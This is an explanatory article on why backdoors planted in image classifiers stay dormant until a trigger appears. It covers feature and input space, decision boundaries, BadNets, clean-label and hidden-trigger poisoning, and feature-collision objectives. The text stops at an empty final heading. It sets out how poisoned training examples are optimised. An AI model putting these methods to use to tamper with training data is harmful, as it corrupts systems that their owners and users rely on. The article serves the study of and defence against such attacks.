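# Why backdoors in classifiers stay dormant until the trigger appears: input space, feature space and decision boundaries

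## What are a backdoor, a feature space and a decision boundary?

An image classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "dog", "stop sign" or "the digit 7". Its makers collect labelled images, called the training data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights of a neural network until the network's outputs match the labels. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker adds to the classifier, most often by tampering with the training data. The backdoored classifier still labels ordinary images correctly, but when an image contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, it returns a label the attacker chose. The trigger can be as small as a sticker on a traffic sign.

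The attacker wants the classifier to label images from one class, the source class, as another, the target class. In the simplest kind of backdoor, the training data include source-class images that carry the trigger and are labelled as the target class. The network learns to link the trigger with that label as it would learn any other regularity in the data. This does not explain the attack in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020), in which no training image contained the trigger and every label looked right to a person. The resulting classifiers got about 98% of ordinary test images right, but the trigger, a small patch of random colours, made them misclassify more than half of the source-class images that carried it.

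The usual explanation for why a backdoor stays dormant is geometric. It treats each image as one point in the space of pixels and another in the space of the network's internal activations.

### Two spaces and one boundary

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size that Saha and colleagues used, consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. This makes it a point in a space with 150,528 axes, called input space. Distance in this space measures how much two images differ in their pixel values. Researchers use either the Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) or the maximum distance (the largest difference at any one pixel value). Two images with a maximum distance of up to 16, on a scale from 0 to 255, can still look nearly the same to a person.

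The other space lies inside the network. Li, Ding and Gao (2018), in *On the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, divide a classifier into two parts, and the division fits most common architectures. The feature extractor passes an image x through many layers and produces a shorter list of numbers, the feature vector h(x). The final layer then computes a score for each class k:

score of class k = wₖ · h(x) + bₖ

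Here wₖ is a list of weights for class k and bₖ is a constant. The classifier returns the class with the highest score. The feature vector is also a point, in feature space. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) defines feature space as the activations of the layer just before the final one, because this layer encodes high-level, semantic properties of the image. In one of the networks attacked in the paper, feature space has 2,048 dimensions. Two photographs of dogs can be close together in feature space even if they have almost no pixel values in common.

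The decision boundary between two classes is the set of points at which their scores tie. For classes 1 and 2 the condition is

(w₁ − w₂) · h(x) + (b₁ − b₂) = 0

In feature space this is the equation of a flat surface, which is a line with two features, a plane with three and a hyperplane with 2,048. In input space the same condition usually describes a curved surface, because h is not linear. *Supervised Classification* (2017), an overview of the field, states the general rule that a linear classifier applied after a nonlinear transformation acts on the original data as a nonlinear classifier.

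Suppose, for example, that an image has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and that the feature extractor squares each of them, giving the features z₁ = x₁² and z₂ = x₂². If the final layer separates the classes along the line z₁ + z₂ = 1, the decision boundary is a straight line in feature space but the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1 in input space. The feature extractor also changes distances. The inputs (0.9, 0) and (−0.9, 0) are 1.8 units apart, but both have the feature vector (0.81, 0), so no choice of final-layer weights can give them different labels.

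Li and colleagues showed the same contrast in trained networks. They trained networks with only two features, so that they could plot both spaces, on five artificial data sets of 5,000 points each. In two of the data sets, no straight line could separate the classes. The boundaries that curved in input space were straight in feature space. The researchers also proved that if the training loss falls to zero, the direction of the final layer converges to that of the maximum-margin boundary, the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest training points on either side. Only those nearest points determine where it lies, which is one reason to expect that a few oddly placed training examples could turn it. However, the theorem describes a limit of very long training, and they ran their experiments without common safeguards against overfitting such as weight decay, so an ordinary network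 may follow this result only roughly.

### BadNets: a visible trigger and a wrong label

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the standard demonstration of a backdoor. In its scenario, a user pays someone else to train a network and then tests it on held-out images. The dishonest trainer copies some of the training images, puts the trigger on the copies, gives them the attacker's label and adds them to the training set.

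Gu and colleagues first attacked a network that reads handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. That corner is always dark in ordinary digit images, so they could not set off the backdoor by accident. The researchers tried all 90 pairs of source and target digits. On ordinary digits, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the backdoor, and in some cases it was slightly lower. On digits with the bright pixel, the network returned the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time. The user's test images don't contain the bright pixel, so measuring accuracy on them would not reveal the backdoor.

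The second case was a detector of American traffic signs, and one of its triggers was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the detector without a backdoor. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the backdoored detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. But when the trigger was a picture of a bomb, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs dropped from 88.3% to 76.3%, so a user who checked each class separately, rather than just the average, might have become suspicious.

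Gu and colleagues also compared the average activations in the last convolutional layer of a traffic-sign network for images with and without the trigger. Three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger did not affect the others. In geometric terms, the trigger moved images along axes of that layer's activation space where ordinary images had values near zero.

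### Correct labels, and then no trigger at all

The weakness of BadNets is that its poisoned images have wrong labels, which are easy to notice. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each label fitted its image. The 300 worst fits included about 20 of the poisoned images, all with plainly wrong labels.

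Clean-label poisoning removes this clue because every poisoned example carries the label a human would give it. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, instead defines the term as poisoning in which the attacker controls training examples but not their labels. The two definitions mostly cover the same attacks, since an attacker who cannot change the labels has to accept the ones a labeller would assign.

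Correct labels make the attack harder. Turner and colleagues first put the trigger only on images that already belonged to the target class. Even at a poisoning rate of 25%, the attack exceeded 50% success for only one class. The network can classify a correctly labeled image of a bird from the bird itself, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger. The attack succeeded only after they altered the poisoned images to make their normal content harder to classify, which left the trigger as the easier cue. The trigger remained in the training data, though they also tested fainter versions.

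In the hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues, each poisoned example looks like an ordinary target-class image, shows no trigger, and carries the target class's label. Its feature vector, however, lies close to that of a source-class image with the trigger pasted on. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, traces both clean-label methods to feature collision, in which two images that differ in input space have nearly the same feature vector.

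| Attack | Is the label wrong? | Is the trigger in the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (Gu and colleagues) | Yes | Yes |
| Label-consistent attack (Turner and colleagues) | No | Yes |
| Hidden-trigger attack (Saha and colleagues) | No | No |

Clean-label poisoning can work without a trigger. Shafahi and colleagues used it to make a network misclassify one particular test image, which they left unaltered. That is targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor as defined here, because there is no pattern that an attacker could later add to other images, but its geometry is closely related to that of a backdoor.

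### Two meanings of "dormant"

Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write that backdoors "remain dormant until the trigger appears". They are describing the trained model, which has learned a response to the trigger that ordinary inputs do not evoke. Every successful backdoor, including BadNets, is dormant in this sense.

People also describe a trigger as dormant, or hidden, when it is missing from the training data. This description concerns only the images, so it applies whether or not anyone trains a network on them. Of the attacks in the table, only the hidden-trigger attack keeps the trigger out of the training data.

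The difference affects whether a search of the training images can find the backdoor. Looking for an odd recurring patch can reveal the one that BadNets uses, but will find nothing in the hidden-trigger case. Measuring accuracy only on ordinary images will probably miss both backdoors. The two kinds of dormancy also need separate explanations. One is how training can teach a network to respond to a pattern that no training image contains. The other is why the changed network still treats ordinary images as before, which would need explaining even if the attacker had left the trigger visible in the training images.

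### What researchers measure, and which layers they train

Two numbers describe a backdoored classifier. Write C(x) for the label it returns, y for the correct label, t for the target class and T(x) for the image x with the trigger added. Then:

clean accuracy = probability that C(x) = y

attack success rate = probability that C(T(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t

A working backdoor scores high on both. Turner and colleagues include the condition y ≠ t in their definition to exclude test images that already belong to the target class. Abbasi and colleagues omit this condition, so with ten equally common classes, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would score 10% on their measure. Attack success rates from different papers are therefore not always comparable. Some attacks aim at a single source class, and for these only triggered images from that class count. Saha and colleagues mostly use two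 classes in their experiments and report accuracy on triggered source images, so a low number means the attack succeeded. With two classes, an accuracy of 43.7% corresponds to an attack success rate of 56.3%.

The geometry depends heavily on which layers the victim trains. In frozen-feature training, which is common among people with few images of their own, the victim takes a pretrained feature extractor, leaves it unchanged, and trains only the final layer. Each image's feature vector stays the same, and training moves only the flat boundary. In end-to-end training, all the layers change, so the points move as well as the boundary. An attacker who worked out in advance where a poisoned example would sit in feature space therefore cannot rely on it staying there. The main experiments of Saha and colleagues used frozen features, while Shafahi and colleagues studied both arrangements.

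A backdoor can partly survive retraining. Gu and colleagues adapted their backdoored detector of American traffic signs to Swedish ones, as a user might, by retraining the last three layers and keeping the convolutional layers below them. The Swedish version scored 74.9% on ordinary signs but only 61.6% on signs with the trigger, because part of the backdoor had survived in the convolutional layers.

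### Backdoors and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. It resembles a triggered image, especially when the alteration is a universal perturbation, a fixed change that fools a network on many different images. But adversarial examples work on networks that nobody has tampered with, and Gu and colleagues call them "bugs in non-malicious models". A backdoor exists because someone interfered before or during training, or altered the finished weights.

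The two attackers also work in a different order. An attacker making an adversarial example starts with a trained network and searches for a change to the input that fools it, often using many queries. A backdoor attacker typically chooses the trigger first and then makes the network respond to it. According to *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), adversarial examples exploit differences between model and human behavior, whereas backdoors exploit the model's capacity to learn more associations than its makers intended.

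Researchers can test whether a backdoor causes the errors by training the same network on clean data and showing it the same triggered images. If the clean network also misclassifies them, the trigger patch is covering the object or acting as an adversarial example, and the poisoned training data did not cause the errors. Saha and colleagues ran this control, and their clean networks classified 98.7% of the triggered source images correctly.

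The hidden-trigger attack nevertheless borrows from research on adversarial examples. Its poisoned examples are target-class images with small pixel changes that move them a long way in feature space, and adversarial examples rely on the same kind of change. Shafahi and colleagues note that training on the poisoned images in their own attack resembles adversarial training, a defence in which the network learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels.

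## How can an image look like one class and be represented as another?

The hidden-trigger attack relies on feature collisions, which are possible because distance in input space and distance in feature space are only loosely related. A feature extractor cancels some large pixel changes and magnifies some small ones.

### Why pixel distance and feature distance come apart

Large changes to an image can have little or no effect on its features because the extractor produces far fewer numbers than it takes in. Caffenet, a widely used image classifier of the mid-2010s, takes in 154,587 numbers, and its second-to-last layer, FC7, produces 4,096. If the extractor were linear, at least 150,491 independent directions of pixel change would leave all 4,096 features unchanged. Real extractors are not linear, but they lose detail too. *Mimic and Fool* (2019), which describes an attack built on this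 loss, notes that convolutional networks discard much of an image's spatial information between their lower and higher layers. This helps with classification, since moving a dog to another part of the picture doesn't change its class, but it also lets very different images share nearly the same feature vector.

The opposite effect comes from adding up many tiny changes. Take the simplest possible feature, a weighted sum of all the pixel values:

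feature = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A 224 by 224 colour image has n = 150,528 values. Let all the weights have the same size, some positive and some negative, and let their squares add up to 1. Each weight is then 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026, in size. Now change every pixel value by 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. Each change shifts the feature by only about 0.04, but all the shifts go the same way, and together they come to

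16 × √150,528 ≈ 6,200

If coin flips decide the direction of each change instead, most of the shifts cancel and the feature typically moves by about 16. Both altered images are equally far from the original in maximum distance and in Euclidean distance, but the feature moves almost 400 times as far in the first.

For comparison, suppose the pixel values of two unrelated photographs typically differ by 80 (root mean square), and the pattern of positive and negative weights has nothing to do with what the photographs show. The feature then typically differs between them by about 80. So faint noise with the right signs can move this feature much further than swapping the whole photograph for another. Large changes can also cancel, because raising one pixel value by 100 and lowering another with the same weight by 100 leaves the sum unchanged.

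But a network's feature vector has thousands of entries, and a single set of pixel changes has to bring all of them to particular values at once. The weighted sum alone doesn't show that this is possible.

### Matching the features of a different photograph

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, showed that small changes to a photograph can often make a network represent it much like a photograph from another class. They took pairs of photographs from different classes and searched for changes to the first that would bring its activations at a chosen layer as close as possible to those of the second. No pixel value could change by more than 10 out of 255. At Caffenet's FC7 layer, the distance between the two sets of activations fell to an average of 12% of its original value. In a test with 100 pairs, Caffenet never assigned the altered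 image its original class. In 95 cases it assigned the class of the second photograph, although the search did not use class labels.

For 71% of the pairs, the altered image and the second photograph also had the same three nearest training images in feature space. Adversarial examples made only to produce a wrong label did not lie among natural images in this way.

At each layer of the network, Sabour and colleagues compared the units that were active for the original image with those active for the altered one. They measured the overlap as the number of units active for both images, divided by the number active for either. It fell from 78% in the first convolutional layer to 60% in the third, 33% in the fifth and 12% at FC7, so by FC7 the change had replaced most of the active units.

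The weighted-sum example with 150,528 weights explains how small changes can add up, but not how they reproduce a whole feature vector. When the researchers replaced the network with its best linear approximation around the original image and repeated the search, at least 80% of the distance at FC7 remained. A likely reason is that a linear approximation keeps roughly the same units switched on, whereas the search on the real network worked by switching many of them off and others on.

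The effect also does not depend on anything the network has learned. With one kind of random weights, the remaining distance at FC7 was again 12%, and with another kind it was 26%. Sabour and colleagues concluded that the structure of deep networks may be part of the cause. The number of features matters less than one might expect. Caffenet's second convolutional layer has more activations than the image has pixel values, and the layer that normalises its output has fewer than a quarter as many activations as the convolutional layer, but the search left about 66% of the distance in both.

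The search often failed on handwritten digits and other low-resolution images, where the researchers had to allow pixel changes so large that traces of the second image became visible. That fits the arithmetic above, because a digit image of 28 by 28 grey pixels has only 784 values, and the same calculation gives a shift of 448 instead of 6,200. The search also often failed at FC7 in a copy of Caffenet further trained on photographic styles, and the number of pixels cannot explain that.

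Feature collisions are older than deep learning. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) cites earlier work in which researchers gave any two images almost identical features in SIFT, a hand-designed set of image features. It also discusses the apparent contradiction that researchers can often reconstruct a recognisable image from its features, which suggests that the features retain what matters, yet tiny changes to an image can make its features misleading. The paper proposes that the necessary noise is very unlikely to occur in natural images. A feature extractor can therefore produce sensible features for every photograph its makers test and still allow collisions.

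### From one test image to a cluster of triggered images

Shafahi and colleagues turned this kind of search into a poisoning method. Write h for the feature extractor, b for the ordinary image that the attacker alters, and v for the image whose features it should match. The poisoned example is the image p that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖h(p) − h(v)‖² + β‖p − b‖²

The first term is the squared distance between p and v in feature space. The second is the squared distance between p and b in input space, multiplied by the constant β. This term keeps the poisoned example looking like b, so that a person will give it b's label. If β is very small, p may differ visibly from b, and if it is very large, p may stay too close to b for its features to reach those of v.

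The vocabulary of these papers is confusing, because "source" and "target" change places:

| Paper | Name for the altered image | Name for the image whose features it should match |
|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues | Source | Guide |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Base | Target |
| Saha and colleagues | Target | Patched source |

*Poison Frogs* uses "base" for the class that the attacker wants the model to output, which is called the target class here. In that paper, "target" means a single test image.

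Shafahi and colleagues stopped their search when p and v were less than 3 units apart in feature space, or when it had used up its allotted steps. They chose 3 because it was the smallest distance between any two training images. A search that reached this threshold therefore put a picture of a dog about as close to a particular fish as the two most similar training images were to each other.

The objective of Saha and colleagues has the same two ingredients. Let s be a source-class image and T(s) its triggered version. The attacker looks for the p that minimises

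‖h(p) − h(T(s))‖², subject to ‖p − b‖∞ < ε

Here b is an ordinary target-class image, and ‖·‖∞ is the maximum distance. The image to match now carries the trigger, so the training data contains information about the trigger but not the trigger itself. *Poison Frogs* penalizes pixel changes, whereas the hidden-trigger attack allows any change up to the limit ε, usually 16 out of 255. The exact limit had little effect on the attack success rate, which was 54%, 56% and 58% with limits of 8, 16 and 32. These differences are much smaller than the variation between class pairs.

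A poisoned example that matches one triggered image is not much of a backdoor. Saha and colleagues expected a model trained on it to fail perhaps only on that same photograph, with the trigger in that same spot. They therefore aimed at the whole cluster of triggered source images, with different photographs and different trigger positions. For a single poisoned example, the average squared distance to this cluster splits into two parts:

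average of ‖h(p) − h(T(s))‖² = ‖h(p) − μ‖² + spread of the cluster

The point μ is the centre of the cluster, and the spread is the average squared distance of the triggered images from that centre. Changing p does not affect the spread, so the best p is the one whose features lie nearest to μ.

The centre of a scattered cluster can represent it poorly. If half the triggered images had the value 0 on some feature and the other half had the value 10, the best single point would be 5, where there are no triggered images. Saha and colleagues dealt with this by optimising many poisoned examples together and matching each to a different triggered image, which spreads them over the cluster.

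A poisoned example near μ takes on features of the source class in general as well as features of the trigger, because μ is the average feature vector of ordinary source-class images plus the trigger direction, the average shift that the trigger causes. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024), a study of hidden-trigger attacks that use real objects as triggers, separates the same two components. To check for source-class features, the researchers removed the real source-class images from the training set and relabelled the poisoned images as the source class. They concluded that the pixel changes contained features representative of that class. When they plotted the feature vectors, only some of the poisoned images lay close to triggered source images, so a working attack does not seem to need a tight collision for every poisoned example.

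A wider cluster is harder to represent with a small number of poisoned examples. In a test with 20 classes, Saha and colleagues' attack succeeded 69% of the time when the triggered images came from one source class and 31% of the time when they could come from any class. Chance would give 5%. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes as a drawback that most attacks based on feature collision can move only images of the source class to the target class.

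### A collision holds in one particular extractor

Every distance in feature space depends on h, so a claim that two images have nearly the same features must specify the network and layer that produced them. In the main experiments of Saha and colleagues, the attacker computed the collisions in the same pretrained extractor that the victim then used and left unchanged, which is the most favourable case for the attacker.

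The choice of layer matters even within one network. If two images match exactly at some layer, they also match at every later layer, because the later activations depend only on the earlier ones. The reverse does not hold. When Sabour and colleagues matched images at FC7 and then reconstructed pictures from the activations of each layer, the pictures from the lower layers still looked more like the original, while those from the higher layers looked like the second photograph. Saha and colleagues also tried computing their collisions two layers further down, in the last convolutional layer. With only the final layer in training, the attack still worked, at 50% instead of 56%. (If the victim retrains the layers in between as well, the collision can come apart.)

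Collisions carry over to other networks much less reliably. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, tested this with targeted poisoning, using five altered pictures of ships to try to make a classifier label one particular frog as a ship. They computed the collisions in 18 networks at once, covering six architectures, and then tried the poisoned images on eight victim networks with frozen feature extractors. Six of the victims had an architecture from that set but different random starting weights. The success rate never exceeded 50% on any of the eight. Knowing the architecture was evidently not enough, because two training runs of the same architecture produce different feature spaces.

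Forcing collisions in many extractors at once also left visible traces in the images. In another example, where pictures of hooks had to match a picture of a fish, Zhu and colleagues found a fish's tail in one poisoned image and almost a whole fish in another. They attribute this to the number of constraints, since each network adds hundreds or thousands of features that the image has to match. Faint noise can make an image resemble a fish to one extractor, but an image that has to resemble a fish to 18 of them starts to look like one. Zhu and colleagues raised the success rate to about half or more on most of the victims by surrounding the frog's feature vector with poisoned examples instead of seeking exact collisions.

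An altered image is more likely to be misclassified by another network than to match the intended photograph's features there. Sabour and colleagues tested their altered images on other networks, which misclassified 54% of them on average, but usually not as the class of the photograph whose features the image was supposed to match. Something in the noise disturbed these networks too, without moving the image to the same place in feature space.

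*DRL-CLBA*, a July 2026 preprint on speech classification, reports results more favourable to the attacker. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) altered recordings of spoken commands so that their features approached those of recordings containing a hidden trigger sound. The attack success rate was 88% to 91% when the attacker and the victim used the same network, and 77% to 84% when the victim used a different one. These rates were measured after the victim had trained on the poisoned recordings. Nobody measured how close those recordings came to the triggered ones in the victim's feature space, so the rates don't show that the collisions survived the change of network. The data, triggers and goal also differ from those of Zhu and colleagues, so the two sets of figures don't contradict each other.

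Two further results from the preprint suggest that closeness in features is only part of why a poisoned example works. Huang and colleagues added a reward for recordings that the attacker's network still assigned to the target class. This reward works partly against a collision, since the triggered recordings belong to another class, but without it the success rate fell, on one network from 88% to 75%. The researchers also tried matching features from an intermediate layer instead of the second-to-last, and success dropped to between 23% and 72%. They write that the attack got worse with deeper layers, but also that it relies mainly on high-level features, which normally come from deep layers, so it is unclear which layers did badly.

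The need for an extractor remains a practical limit. In their 2025 survey, Abbasi and colleagues write that clean-label and feature-collision attacks typically require detailed knowledge of the victim's model, or substitute data, and more elaborate optimisation than attacks that use wrong labels. *Checkerboard* (2026) avoids the need for an extractor by using a fixed pattern derived from a formula, without training any network, and reports better results than earlier clean-label attacks with similarly small pixel changes. However, the victim's network learns from this pattern in the training images, whereas the hidden-trigger attack is puzzling because its trigger never appears in them.

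### Extractors that resist small changes

If collisions depend on the extractor, a different kind might not allow them. The 2015 paper on pre-images suggested that a sufficiently regular representation would avoid the issue. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) tested a similar idea with networks trained on adversarial examples.

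The researchers first ran the matching search on a standard network with no limit on pixel changes. The altered image tended to look nearly identical to the starting image, because the search found a matching feature vector close by. With an adversarially trained network of the same architecture, the altered image looked like the image whose features it had to match. The researchers then limited the Euclidean size of the change. They could still get close to the desired features in the standard network, but in the adversarially trained one they could not do so until the limit was much larger than the changes that network had learned to withstand.

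This would be a serious obstacle for a hidden-trigger attack, because a poisoned example whose features match those of a triggered source image would have to look like a source-class image. A careful labeller would then not give it the target class's label. But Engstrom and colleagues tested pairs of ordinary photographs and did not poison any training data. They also used a gradient-based search, which can miss a nearby match even when one exists. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images somewhat, so a victim who downloads a standard pretrained extractor will probably get one in which collisions are easy to find.

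## How does a classifier learn a trigger it has never been shown?

Suppose a victim uses frozen-feature training on data that include hidden-trigger poisoned examples. None of the training images contains the trigger in input space. But the final layer works only with feature vectors, and the poisoned images' vectors are nearly the same as those that source images with the trigger would produce. The trigger is therefore present in feature space, with the target class's label.

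### The argument in steps

With two classes, a single number decides the label. Subtract the source class's score from the target class's score and call the difference g:

g(x) = w · h(x) + c

Here w is the difference between the two classes' weights and c is the difference between their constants. The classifier returns the target class when g(x) is positive and the source class when it is negative. The argument has four steps:

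1. A poisoned example p looks like a target-class image, but its feature vector is close to that of a triggered source image T(s).
2. It carries the target class's label, because that is the label a person would give it.
3. A final layer trained only on clean data would put p on the source side of the boundary, since its features are those of a source-class image with a patch. Given p's label, that is an error, and training changes w and c until g(p) is positive.
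4. The value of g depends on an image only through its feature vector. Whatever makes g(p) positive therefore raises g(T(s)) by nearly the same amount, and the triggered source image crosses the boundary too.

Shafahi and colleagues made this argument for a single unaltered test image, and Saha and colleagues applied it to triggers. It is still the usual explanation. Huang and colleagues, for example, describe their 2026 attack on speech classifiers the same way.

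How close is close enough? The two scores can differ by no more than

|g(p) − g(T(s))| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖h(p) − h(T(s))‖

Dividing a score by ‖w‖ gives the distance from the boundary. So if training puts p on the target side, and T(s) is closer to p than p is to the boundary, then T(s) is also on the target side. Zhu and colleagues state the same condition. The condition fails if training leaves p on the source side, for instance because many clean source images nearby outweigh it. It can also fail if training moves p only just across the boundary, because a triggered image that matches p imperfectly can then remain on the source side.

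### An example with two features

Imagine an extractor with only two features. The first, a, measures how much an image looks like the target class rather than the source class. The second, b, measures evidence of the trigger.

| Image | a | b | Label in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean source image | −1 | 0 | Source |
| Clean target image | 1 | 0 | Target |
| Poisoned example | −1 | 2 | Target |
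| Triggered source image | −1 | 2 | (not in the training data) |

Without the poisoned example, the widest-margin boundary is the line a = 0, which lies 1 unit from each clean image. The final layer gives b no weight, so the score is g = a, and a source image scores −1 with or without the trigger.

The line a = 0 puts the poisoned example on the wrong side. Adding that example to the training data changes the widest-margin boundary to a + b = 0 and the score to g = a + b. The clean source and target images still score −1 and 1, while the poisoned example and the triggered source image both score −1 + 2 = 1. The boundary has turned by 45 degrees and now lies 1/√2, or about 0.71, from the clean images. They keep their labels but have a smaller margin, which matters once real images scatter around these points.

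The example uses the widest-margin boundary because, as Li, Ding and Gao proved, very long training tends towards it. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved this for logistic regression without a constant term, which suits the example because both of its boundaries pass through the origin. They also showed that convergence is very slow, so a real training run will usually stop before reaching that boundary. The triggered source image still changes sides, because it has the same features as the poisoned example and any boundary that fits the poisoned example puts both on the same side.

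The strength of the trigger affects how far the boundary has to turn. If the trigger shifts images by t units along b instead of 2, the boundary turns by arctan(2/t) and the clean margin becomes t/√(4 + t²):

| Shift caused by the trigger | Turn of the boundary | Margin of the clean images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76° | 0.24 |
| 1 | 63° | 0.45 |
| 2 | 45° | 0.71 |
| 4 | 27° | 0.89 |

If a trigger changes the features only slightly, the poisoned example lies very close to the clean source image in feature space, and the boundary has to pass through the narrow gap between them. A stronger trigger moves the example farther away, so a small rotation of the boundary is enough to separate the two.

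The example is unrealistic in that the number of poisoned examples has no effect. The widest-margin boundary depends only on where the nearest points are, so a single poisoned example at (−1, 2) turns it as far as a hundred would. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a similar problem in which the number does matter. In its model, the points of each class scatter around a centre, and a linear classifier minimises its average squared error. The attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a fraction π of the source-class examples and relabels them as the target class. Those labels are wrong, as in BadNets, but a clean-label attacker who achieves exact collisions gives the final layer the same vectors and labels.

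For small π, the boundary tilts in proportion to πα. A triggered test image lies a further α along the trigger direction, so the tilt changes its score in proportion to πα². An attacker with a hundredth as many poisoned examples would therefore need a trigger ten times as strong for the same effect. Seddik and Seddik confirmed this relationship for linear classifiers in simulations, though they drew the training points from distributions fitted to image data sets, not from the images themselves.

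### Between the poisoned examples

Exact collisions are not necessary. Zhu and colleagues proved that if a linear final layer assigns several poisoned examples to one class, it also assigns every weighted average of their feature vectors to that class. Take poisoned examples p₁ to pₖ and weights λ₁ to λₖ that are not negative and add up to 1. Their weighted average is

z = λ₁h(p₁) + … + λₖh(pₖ)

and its score is

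w · z + c = λ₁g(p₁) + … + λₖg(pₖ)

The constant c can be split among the terms because the weights add up to 1. If every g(pⱼ) is positive, the right-hand side is positive too, which completes the proof for two classes. With more classes, the same calculation applies to the target class's lead over each other class.

In the two-feature example, poisoned examples at (−2, 2) and (0, 2) would each be 1 unit from the triggered source image at (−1, 2). But that image is halfway between them, so any straight boundary that puts both poisoned examples on the target side also puts the triggered image there.

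Zhu and colleagues also proved the converse. If a point is not a weighted average of the poisoned examples, some linear classifier assigns all of those examples to the target class but not that point. A triggered image can therefore be close to a poisoned example and still keep its source label. Suppose the boundary is a + b = 0, the single poisoned example is at (−1, 2), and a triggered source image lands at (−1.2, 1.1). The poisoned example is its nearest neighbour in the training data, 0.92 units away, compared with 1.12 for the clean source image. But a + b is −0.1 for the triggered image, so it keeps the source label. Zhu and colleagues give a similar two-dimensional example, in which the two training points nearest to the attacked image are both poisoned but a linear classifier still labels the image correctly.

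The guarantee is also fragile. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, point out that a search for poisoned examples has met its objective once the attacked image is just inside the region they enclose. The image therefore tends to end up near the edge, and a slightly different feature extractor can put it outside.

### Why unseen photographs can follow

A backdoor has to work on photographs that the attacker has never seen, and the result about weighted averages does not explain how it could. The extractor that Saha and colleagues attacked produces 4,096 features, but the weighted averages of 100 poisoned examples span at most 99 dimensions of that space. The features of a new triggered image would almost certainly fall outside the set of those averages.

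This is a general problem in high dimensions. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new point is almost never a weighted average of the points in a data set. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that test images fall outside the region covered by such averages, though not very far, even in a learned feature space with only 64 dimensions.

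A better explanation is that a linear layer responds to the same shift in the same way everywhere. For a source image s, write

h(T(s)) = h(s) + δ + r

where δ is the trigger direction, the average shift that the trigger causes, and r is whatever is particular to this image and this position of the patch. Then

g(T(s)) = g(s) + w · δ + w · r

The middle term, w · δ, is the same for every image. Training increases it because the data contain clean source images with the source label and poisoned examples, with the target label, that resemble source images plus δ. The final layer can separate these two groups most easily by giving weight to δ. After training, the trigger shifts every source image towards the target class by the same amount, whether or not the image lies near a poisoned example.

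The trigger does not always push an image across the decision boundary. In the two-feature example, it adds 2 to the score. A source image at (−1, 0) has its score raised from −1 to 1 and crosses the boundary, but one with stronger class evidence, at (−3, 0), reaches only −1 and keeps its original class. On this account, a backdoor in the final layer should work on some source images and fail on others, and it should work more often when the trigger is stronger or there are more poisoned examples.

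Aghakhani and colleagues measured a similar effect without a trigger, using photographs of individual objects. When they built the poisoned examples around several photographs of an object, 49.6% of unseen photographs of that object changed class. Building them around a single photograph was clearly less effective.

### One poisoned image against one test image

The early experiments that established the argument were published between 2018 and 2020 and used image classifiers that are now old. The cleanest test of the moving decision boundary is in *Poison Frogs*, where there was no trigger and the attacker knew exactly which image to target.

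Shafahi and colleagues used InceptionV3, a network pretrained on a large collection of photographs, and retrained only its final layer to distinguish dogs from fish. The training set had 900 images of each class. For each of 1,099 test images, they made one poisoned example to match its features, added only that example to the training set and retrained the final layer from random weights. All 1,099 test images changed class, with a median confidence of 99.6%. Accuracy on the test set, originally 99.5%, fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and by 0.4 at worst.

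The researchers also compared the decision boundaries of the clean and poisoned classifiers. The angle between them averaged 23 degrees, and most of it developed during the first pass through the training data. This supports step 3 more directly than the success rate does, because it shows that the final layer changed substantially. However, some of the 23 degrees could come from the random starting weights, since this training problem has many solutions.

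The final layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples to fit, so many solutions were possible. With more weights than examples and no duplicate images, a linear layer can fit practically any set of labels, so it was bound to fit the poisoned example too. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the attack's perfect score to this surplus of weights, and warn that 100% is not generally achievable. If a victim trained on 100,000 images with the same 2,048 features, the layer might leave the poisoned example misclassified, and the attack would fail.

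The researchers then added 900 images of cats as a third class. The attack again succeeded in all 100 trials, and accuracy on clean images was 96.4%. They argue that extra classes help the attacker because each one adds 2,048 weights. This overstates the advantage, since every example also constrains the scores of all three classes, but the final layer still fitted all its training images.

### The hidden-trigger experiments

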